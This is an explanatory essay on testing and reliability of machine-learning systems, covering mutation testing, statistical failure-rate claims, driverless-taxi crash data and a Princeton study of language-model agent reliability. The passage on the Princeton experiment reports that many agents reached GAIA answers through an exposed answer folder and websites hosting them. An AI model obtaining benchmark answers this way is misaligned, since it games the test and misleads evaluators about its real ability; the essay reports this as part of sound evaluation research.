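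Some recent work measures outcomes more directly. The 2026 studies of hardware faults compare a faulty run with a normal one, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* examines whether the collections of faulty models that researchers use to judge testing tools contain the faults developers encounter in practice. The goals of DSML's *Dependable and Secure Machine Learning* (2026) include evaluating and monitoring whole systems and analysing their failures, but do not mention coverage. One workshop's goals are weak evidence about the whole field, though a move away from coverage would make sense for language models, where the number of active neurons has no obvious connection to whether an answer is true.

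### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by checking whether it detects deliberately added faults. In a conventional program, a tool might change a plus sign to a minus sign and run the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests do not detect that fault. The tool repeats this for hundreds of changes, called mutants, and counts how many the tests detect.

A tool can change a model's training data or structure and then retrain it. It might mislabel some pictures, delete part of the data or remove a layer. It can also change the weights of a finished model, which takes much less computation because the model does not have to be retrained.

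Mutation testing is useful only to the extent that mutants resemble real faults. Humbatova and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the mutations that other researchers had proposed, and only 6 of the 92 types of real fault had a counterpart. All six counterparts were mutations that require retraining, and none of the mutations that change a finished model's weights matched a fault that developers had reported. A changed weight may resemble a flipped bit in memory, but not a mistake in building the model. A set of tests that detects every weight change could therefore still miss faults caused by wrong labels in the training data.

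Randomness is a further difficulty, because two models will differ a little even if only their random starting numbers are different. Altenbernd and colleagues trained their smallest model from ten different starting points and obtained a final loss of 4.30 ± 0.006. A tester who trains one mutant and one original cannot tell a difference of 0.005 from chance, so has to train each of them several times. For a large language model, this would be far too expensive.

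### Testing the model and testing the system

A model can pass its own tests and still cause a failure once it is part of a larger system. Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract for the model together with the steps that process its output:

for every input *i*: if A(*i*) holds, then G(*i*, M(*i*)) must hold

Here M(*i*) is the output after processing, A is a set of assumptions about the operating conditions, and G is a guarantee. G can allow some incorrect outputs. For example, it could limit how many times in a row the system may miss the same pedestrian, since a car that misses someone in one image can still brake if it detects them in the next.

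Suppose a car brakes too late only if its classifier misses a pedestrian in three consecutive images, and that the classifier misses pedestrians in 1% of test images. If the misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. But if the misses are all pictures of people carrying boards, the classifier may miss such a person in every image until the car hits them. A test on unrelated photographs gives the same 1% in both cases. To see the difference, engineers have to test the system on continuous recordings or on a track. (Estimating a failure rate from such tests is a separate statistical problem.)

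System tests also reveal faults in how the parts work together. The images with misplaced colour values are an example, because the code that loaded them and the model that received them could each have worked as designed. A model may also be accurate on a developer's computer but too slow on the small processor in a vehicle. Santhanam and colleagues therefore treat testing the model and testing the application as separate steps, and want evaluators to run the application on the devices people will use.

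Little research on testing machine learning deals with integrating models into systems. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues cite a review by Riccio and colleagues of 70 papers on the subject, of which 13 dealt with test oracles and only 2 with integration.

System tests can't replace model tests, because a system may hide a model's mistakes. If a radar stops the car every time the classifier fails, the car will pass its tests, and they won't expose the classifier's failures until the radar breaks. System tests are also slower, and when one fails it may be unclear which part to repair. Engineers still need them to learn which of the model's weaknesses matter in the whole system.

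### Why retraining is not an ordinary repair

Developers who find a mistake in a trained model usually add corrected examples and train the model again, which may change its behaviour on any input. When a programmer corrects a line of code, by contrast, other engineers can read the change and often work out what else it affects.

A very small model shows why. Suppose it calculates a score from two features of an object, and calls the object a pedestrian if the score is above zero:

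score = 2 × (leg-like shapes) − 3 × (flat surface)

A pedestrian with a board has the value 1 for both features, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model wrongly outputs "road sign". Retraining on this picture reduces the weight subtracted for flat surface from 3 to 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and corrects the output. But a road sign on two posts has 0.8 for leg-like shapes and 1 for flat surface. Before retraining, its score was 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, which was correct. Its score is now 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the model outputs "pedestrian" and the car will brake for the sign.

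Both pictures depend on the same weight, so changing it for one affects the other. A real network has millions of weights or more, and each influences many outputs. Santhanam and colleagues quote a slogan for this from a paper by Sculley and colleagues: "Change Anything - Changes Everything". The slogan is an exaggeration because most answers usually stay the same after retraining, but nobody can tell from the new weights which answers have changed.

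An average score can hide mistakes that a new model makes and the old one did not. Suppose the old model was right on 950 of 1,000 test pictures and the new one is right on 960. The new model may have corrected 10 mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 30 and made 20 new ones. In the second case, a car that has handled a crossing safely for a year could now fail there. Developers therefore need to compare the two models picture by picture and decide in advance which pictures the new model must not get wrong. Engineers of conventional software call this regression testing. Only 5 of the 70 papers that Riccio and colleagues reviewed were about it.

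Even that comparison covers only labelled inputs, and data from a system in use is usually unlabelled, so the oracle problem returns with every new version. Metamorphic tests help a little because they can run on unlabelled data before and after retraining. Developers can also run both versions on the same new inputs and have people examine only the cases where the outputs differ, which is far less work than labelling everything. If neither check is possible, it may be safer to leave the model unchanged and restrict where the system operates until there is enough data to test a new version.

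## Reliability as a probability of failure

The amount of testing a new version needs depends on the failure rate its developers want to claim. Because engineers express reliability as a probability, they can calculate how many tests that claim requires. The number is manageable for a modest claim, but testing for the failure rates that regulators expect of aircraft would take thousands of years.

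### What a reliability claim needs

A figure such as "99.9% reliable" means little on its own. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a "reliability triangle" whose corners are a definition of failure, an operational envelope (its term for operating conditions) and documented evidence. The evidence supports a claim only about the kind of failure that someone looked for and the conditions in which they looked.

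Suppose a hospital uses a trained model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and one prescription in 100 contains one. If the hospital counts failures per prescription, a program that never gives a warning is 99% reliable. The hospital should therefore count missed warnings per dangerous prescription. It also has to state the conditions its estimate covers, such as adult patients and the drugs now in stock, and collect its evidence under those conditions. Results from adults would not support using the model for children.

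Reliability also needs a measure of use. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest miles for a driverless car and the number of calls to the model for an algorithm. They treat the training data as part of the operating environment, so an object missing from the data falls outside that environment. This seems too generous to developers, who could then excuse almost any mistake by pointing to a gap in their data, even if the missing object, such as a pedestrian carrying a board, does appear on the road.

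Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the amount of use, which statisticians call "exposure". Hong and colleagues examined 126 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects them mainly from news reports. They related 72 to reliability, and 29 of those (40%) involved deaths or injuries. Journalists rarely report harmless failures, so this percentage is not a reliable estimate of how many AI failures hurt someone. The database also does not record how often the systems worked, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

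A system with more failures than another can still have a lower failure rate if it has had more exposure, such as more miles driven. Companies that test driverless cars in California must report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. According to Pan and colleagues, Waymo had 224 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo had driven much further, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, while Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high.

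Even a rate can mislead if events come in clusters. Pan and colleagues could not distinguish an apparent fall of about 2% a month in Waymo's disengagement rate from zero once they allowed for the variance of the monthly counts, which was about twice what independent events would produce. Disengagements are also a poor substitute for crashes, because a dangerous manoeuvre that the test driver does not notice leads to no disengagement.

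The failures and the exposure used to calculate a failure rate must come from the same place. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the autonomous miles are from California alone, while the incidents are from several jurisdictions and include near misses. Both inflate the AI rate, while incidents missing from the database lower it, so the comparison is very weak evidence about whether AI or human drivers are safer.

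### Testing without a failure

Suppose the hospital wants to show that its program misses at most one dangerous combination in 1,000. Let *p* be the probability of failure on each test. If the tests are independent, the program will pass *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital chooses a small number α, such as 0.05, and tests until a program with failure probability *p* would have had at most that chance of passing everything:

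(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln α. Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the right side is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, so the hospital needs 2,995 tests without a failure. Only one prescription in 100 is dangerous, so it will have to go through about 300,000 prescriptions to find that many dangerous ones.

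At this level of confidence, the number of tests needed is approximately 3/*p*, so a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires far fewer additional tests, for a total of 4,603. If the program fails once, the hospital can still support its claim at 95% confidence with about 4,740 tests in total, provided it planned for this beforehand and leaves the program unchanged.

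People easily misread the 95%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This doesn't mean the program has a 95% probability of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on what the hospital knew before testing. If the hospital tests 20 programs that all fall just short of the bound, on average one will pass by luck.

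The method stops working for aircraft. Regulators require that no failure preventing safe flight and landing be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. With an average flight of 90 minutes, this means no more than about one such failure in a billion hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a simple rule to estimate how much testing is needed. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about 50–50. If every failure probability seemed equally likely at the start, the chance is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is close to a half when *n* is large. Engineers would therefore have to test for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to have even odds of another billion without failure. With 1,000 copies running at once, they would still need more than a century. For 95% confidence,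 the formula requires three times as long.

The argument that nobody can demonstrate such low failure rates by testing alone comes from two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. They did not show that such rates are impossible, and the safety record of airliners suggests that engineers do achieve them.

### What prior confidence adds

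Engineers who certify aircraft software have information beyond test results, because they have examined the software's design and construction in detail. Bayesian statistics can combine the two. An assessor begins with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution, and when tests produce no failures, an arbitrary prior chosen for convenience may largely determine the answer.

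Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior distribution. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence, after testing, that the failure rate is within the claimed bound *p*.

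When there have been no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. With probability θ the system only just meets its goal, so its failure rate is ε. With probability 1 − θ its failure rate is just above *p*, which breaks the claim in the way that tests are least likely to reveal. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after *n* tests is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence *c* and solving for *n* gives, for small failure rates,

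*n* ≈ [ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (*p* − ε)

The table applies this to the prescription checker, with a goal of one failure in 10,000, and to cars. Zhao and colleagues took the car figure calculated without prior knowledge from a widely cited RAND Corporation study. The claim for cars is that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The goal is a rate 100 times lower.

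| Confidence, before testing, that the system meets its goal | Dangerous prescriptions without a failure | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (classical calculation) | 2,995 | 275 million |
| 90% | about 830 | 69 million |
| 10% | about 5,710 | 476 million |

Strong prior confidence reduces the required testing by about three-quarters, but weak confidence increases it. In the car example, the two methods require about the same distance when the assessor thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that the cars meet the goal. Prior confidence that the cars meet a goal cannot support a stricter claim, however many miles they drive.

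The method helps less with neural networks because the 90% is harder to justify. For conventional software, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at earlier systems that passed equally rigorous checks and calculating what fraction of them proved free of safety faults in long use. A nuclear plant's protection software may be simple enough for engineers to expect no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts this with driving software, which depends on imperfect learned components and which nobody should expect to be free of faults. Engineers also cannot read a network's design and conclude that it almost never fails.

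A developer could try to base prior confidence on simulation instead. Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. But simulated miles are good evidence only if the simulator produces the situations that cause failures on real roads, and its programmers cannot include situations that they have not thought of. A better source of confidence may be a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, for example one that stops the car, since engineers can check it by ordinary methods. (Whether such a guard can work without learned perception is a separate question, as is multiplying the reliabilities of redundant parts.)

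### Accumulating experience in stages

Even with good prior confidence, nobody can test an aircraft for hundreds of millions of hours before selling it. Engineers can reduce the testing needed at first by seeking confidence in a shorter period of operation, a procedure known as bootstrapping. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had made over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. At first, a regulator needs only enough evidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

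Bloomfield and Rushby combine it with conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then *n* hours without a failure make a further 10*n* hours without one likely. If the first year of service will involve 100,000 hours of flight, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are therefore enough, and a first year without a failure would support a larger fleet in the second. If the fleet grew as fast as this rule allows, total experience would pass a billion hours in the fifth stage.

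Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when there is justified confidence from the start, but adds that early users face a greater risk than later ones. Engineers have grounds to expect only one year without failure in the first year, but two years in total in the second, so their estimate of the failure rate must have fallen in the meantime.

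Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users bear more risk but consider this ethically sound, because the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage and experience only reduces it. They add that airlines report and investigate incidents, and that the American regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. In a statistical model by Peter Bishop, finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating.

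Their reply is convincing for aircraft, where the first stage depends on a thorough examination of the design. For a neural network, there is much less evidence that the first stage is tolerable, so Koopman's main objection still applies. Bootstrapping a driverless taxi also puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk, and they did not agree to take that risk.

Developers of driverless cars may still have no alternative. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can remove the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. It proposes deploying on the basis of an acceptable expected risk, supported by validation, sound engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from the road. This approach openly acknowledges the uncertainty, but someone must still judge how much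 of it the public should accept.

### The record of driverless taxis

Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that few operators of driverless cars publish their mileage. The main exception is Alphabet's Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison excludes motorways, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's taxis drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

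| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Crash with a death | Not reported separately | – | Too few miles to test |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the first three differences. In the third row, Waymo's taxis had about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The size of the difference depends on the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (15 instead of an expected 404), but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less frequent (88 instead of 169). The difference for head-on crashes with an airbag deployment (9 instead of an expected 13) is too small to be statistically significant.

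These latest figures are the company's own, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal regulators require and lets anyone download the data. The method was peer-reviewed in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Jang also cites some outside support, a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless vehicles were in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

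One objection to the injury figures is that driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Jang examined 167 crashes of driverless vehicles from several operators and found that 28% injured someone, against 66% of comparable crashes between human drivers. When someone was in the driverless vehicle, 44% of crashes caused an injury, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes. This is a good answer, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty vehicles.

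The choice of comparison group matters more, because human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them drive old cars. The data therefore show that Waymo's taxis crash less than existing traffic, but not that they drive better than a sober, attentive person. They also provide little evidence about other operating conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the taxis use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and none of the five areas has much snow. The results are fairly consistent within these conditions. In a post by Waymo (2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says the agreement between cities strengthens the conclusions.

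Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. At the 2013 American average, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a one-in-five chance of at most one death over that distance. The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. It is also based on a single, unchanging car and a national death rate that may not fit these cities.

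A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes would very likely also kill fewer people. But the injury rate may give no information about a rare fault that has not yet appeared, such as an update that makes every car misread the same unusual junction.

A single death would also make a strong claim much harder to support. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who has 90% prior confidence in the goal and claims that a car's death rate is at least 62% below that of human drivers. Their method requires 3.88 billion miles to support this claim if there has been one death, while by the same formula about 186 million would be enough if there had been none. The increase is so large because the assessor's prior confidence may rest on the car being almost perfect, and one death is strong evidence against that.

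The public may expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster in Germany, where about 3,200 people now die on the roads each year. They consider a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. Without prior knowledge, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is 100 times lower requires about 27.5 billion miles without a death. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, driving that far would take more than 130 years.

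### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. A benchmark of textbook cases would not be such a sample for the hospital, because doctors make mistakes that textbooks leave out. Even real cases may not be independent. If 3,000 dangerous prescriptions come from 300 patients with ten each, a program that handles one patient's drugs correctly once will probably do so the other nine times, so the sample contains much less information than 3,000 independent cases would. Salako and Muhammad (2026) say in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that successive decisions in a car are at best approximately independent. Use also changes once people trust a program. Doctors who rely on the warnings may check less themselves and send the program more dangerous prescriptions.

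The test oracle must also be right. If the pharmacists overlook half of the program's failures at random, passing 2,995 tests supports a bound of only about one failure in 500. If they overlook every failure involving a new drug because they do not know its risks, the tests support no bound for that drug.

Judging whether a driverless car's safety system acted correctly sometimes requires knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the braking, but the result depends on how well they have modelled the other drivers. The paper's statistics assume that these judgments are correct.

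Salako and Muhammad also show that it is risky to record failures without their type. For example, a log might list four failures but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake. Even if an assessor makes a pessimistic assumption about the missing details, the resulting claim can be dangerously optimistic. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues explain that a worst-case assumption for one measure, such as the average failure rate, need not be the worst case for another, such as confidence in a bound.

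The third assumption is that the future will resemble the past. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing to support the claim of parity with human drivers. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in the car's safety in the first city, but has only a fairly weak comparison between the cities to support confidence in the second.

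More experience in the old conditions may not help much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a less demanding example, in which a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new conditions. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old conditions raises the confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. Further driving in the old conditions cannot resolve the remaining doubt about whether the two sets of conditions are alike.

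Finally, the tests apply to only one version of the model. Since retraining can change any output, a strict assessor would restart the count after every update. Waymo instead pools its miles across software releases, because separating them by release would leave too few for each comparison. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the taxis have affected road safety so far, but it cannot show that the newest release is as safe as the average of the earlier ones. To judge that, Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release.

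The hospital would have the same difficulty. If its doctors write 1,000 prescriptions a day, it will need about 300 days to collect 2,995 dangerous ones, and the supplier may have replaced the model several times by then. The pharmacists can keep the cases as regression tests for each new version. But if the supplier sees the cases and trains the next version on them, that version may pass them all without doing any better on new prescriptions.

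## Reliability of language-model agents

A language-model agent can fail at any step of a task. An airline refund agent, for example, might look up a booking, check the fare rules, question the customer and issue a payment. Developers usually run an agent once on each benchmark task and report its average success rate.

Suppose an airline uses two agents to process ten kinds of refund, and each succeeds in 80% of attempts. The first always completes the same eight kinds and always fails at the other two, so the airline can send those two to its staff and rely on the agent for the rest. The second has an 80% chance of success with every kind, so the airline cannot rely on it for any of them.

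Mean success rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are. An agent that sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder may have the same success rate as one that sometimes deletes it. Pan and colleagues consider mean success the least informative form of evidence. It also omits the steps an agent took, how much use the figure covers, and whether failures depend on one another.

### Running the same task again

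*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), on clinical agents, concludes that a single run can show whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent. Researchers therefore repeat each task and use two measures. If *p* is the probability of success and the runs are independent, then over *k* runs

pass@*k* = probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

passᵏ = probability that every run succeeds = *p*ᵏ

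An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. *TRACE* (2026), which tests assistants for cars, calls the difference between these two measures the consistency gap. In this example, it is 67 percentage points. The gap is zero for the airline's first agent, because it succeeds every time on all eight kinds of refund on which it succeeds at least once.

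Pass@*k* measures the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try five versions of a program and keep the one that works. An airline using an agent to serve customers needs passᵏ, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, because each customer gets only one attempt.

Since *p* is unknown, researchers run a task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate what share of all possible selections of *k* runs contain no failure:

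estimate of passᵏ = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass⁸ is 1/45, or 2.2%.

*AgentWorld* misleadingly presents its pass⁸ estimate as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The estimate is correct on average over many sets of ten runs, but it varies widely from one set to another. Nine successes would have given an estimate of 20%, and ten would have given 100%. Ten runs of one task are therefore too few for a useful estimate of pass⁸.

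Repeating the same tasks does not show how an agent will perform on different ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore distinguishes variation between runs of the same task from variation between tasks, and groups the tasks into scenarios.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, so they measure more than repeated success. Their paper is for ICML 2026, a leading AI conference, and they publish the scores online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, they write that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car making arrived at the same four dimensions independently.

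They use "reliability" more broadly than engineers, who define it as the probability of correct service. They argue that nobody can yet calculate that probability for agents, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure and because agents may encounter almost any request, website or tool. They therefore offer their scores as a working substitute. They leave out availability and maintainability, which depend mainly on the infrastructure that runs a model.

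Consistency is about whether the same task produces the same result. If p̂ is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)²

The product p̂(1 − p̂) is the variance of the outcomes, which reaches its maximum of ¼ when half the runs succeed. The score is therefore 0 for an even split and 1 if all runs end the same way, even if they all fail. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

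An earlier version of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation. It multiplied the variance by *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs, and divided the result by p̂(1 − p̂). The ratio was greater than 1 whenever the outcomes differed, so the score was negative and the program replaced it with 0. Four successes in five runs therefore scored 0, the same as three in five. The corrected scores are 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three.

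The corrected formula still gives agents scores that are too high when there are few runs, because they can agree by luck. If an agent had exactly an 80% chance of success on every task, its average score over many tasks with five runs each would be 0.36 + 4(0.8)(0.2)/5, or about 0.49, compared with 0.36 for unlimited runs. The researchers chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate the score for unlimited runs.

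They also measure whether an agent takes the same types of action each time, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary between successful runs. An agent may use 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which makes budgeting hard.

Robustness is about whether success survives a change in the surroundings:

robustness = accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1

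If rewording the instructions reduces an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to wording is 72/80, or 0.9. The researchers calculate similar ratios for tool failures and changes in data format.

Predictability is about whether an agent can tell how likely it is to have succeeded. Calibration compares its stated confidence with its actual success rate. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A third measure, the Brier score, rewards both. In the version where higher is better, it is

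1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose that two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. The first always gives its confidence as 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its successes from its failures. It scores 0.79. The second gives 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed, and scores 0.97. It is less well calibrated but far more useful, because people can check only the tasks with low confidence.

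Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

The researchers give minor violations a severity of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and severe ones 1, and multiply severity by frequency to calculate risk. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks therefore has the same risk (0.02) as one that commits a severe violation in 2%, although few companies would treat them as equal. The overall reliability score excludes safety and averages the other three dimensions, so that a good average cannot hide a dangerous agent. But the separate safety score is also an average, so it can obscure the difference between frequent minor violations and rare severe ones. Pan and colleagues, who calculate risk the same way, warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic.

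### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, the first of which was the 165-question validation set of GAIA. The questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has a short answer that a program can check. People typically get more than 90% right.

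The other benchmark, tau-bench, simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes a database of bookings. It succeeds if the database ends in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Such errors distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

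Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where possible. Outcomes still varied, because rounding and server load can slightly change a model's calculations. A language model then reworded each task in five ways, with typing mistakes and abbreviations like those of real users. In other tests, the researchers changed the format of data and tools or injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into tool calls with probability 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record of its actions for violations.

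The team also had to stop agents from looking up the answers to GAIA. The software that ran the agents gave them access to a folder containing the answers, and a file path revealed the name of the benchmark. Many agents went directly to websites that hosted the answers. The team blocked these ways of getting the answers for the final version.

### Where reliability lagged and where it improved

The researchers conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because an agent on the open web can fail in many more ways.

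Princeton's *Provider* page for Google allows a comparison between generations:

| Google models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability score | Consistency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
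| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | tau-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | tau-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

Accuracy rose more than reliability in every row, but the two scales are hard to compare. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed only 17% of its tasks and still scored 0.69 for reliability, so reliability scores have much less room to rise. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining shortfall that each generation removed. On GAIA, the newer Flash model had 61% fewer failures than the older one but only a 38% smaller shortfall in reliability, so the lag is real. On tau-bench, the two reductions were nearly equal, at 53% and 50%, so the lag there is partly an effect of the scale.

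Consistency improved little. The researchers describe outcome consistency as low across all the models, but the corrected scores are better than that description suggests. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87. A task with mixed outcomes across five runs loses either 0.64 or 0.96 points, so Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 0.71, which means between 30% and 45% did. An airline would find either figure troubling, though both agents gave the same outcome in all five runs on most tasks.

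Consistency also depends heavily on the type of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, overall consistency is 0.84 on tau-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Agents generally chose similar types of action from run to run but varied their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 80%, but its average discrimination score was 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

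Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but several lost accuracy when users worded a request differently. The agents may have handled faults well partly because the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the experiment followed that procedure, an agent received an error in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

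The most recent leading models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on tau-bench. However, a language model judged the violations, and it may have missed some or misjudged their severity.

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are very few. The researchers also used only one scaffold (supporting software) per benchmark, and a different one might change the scores. Running models at zero temperature probably made them look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

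### Newer models

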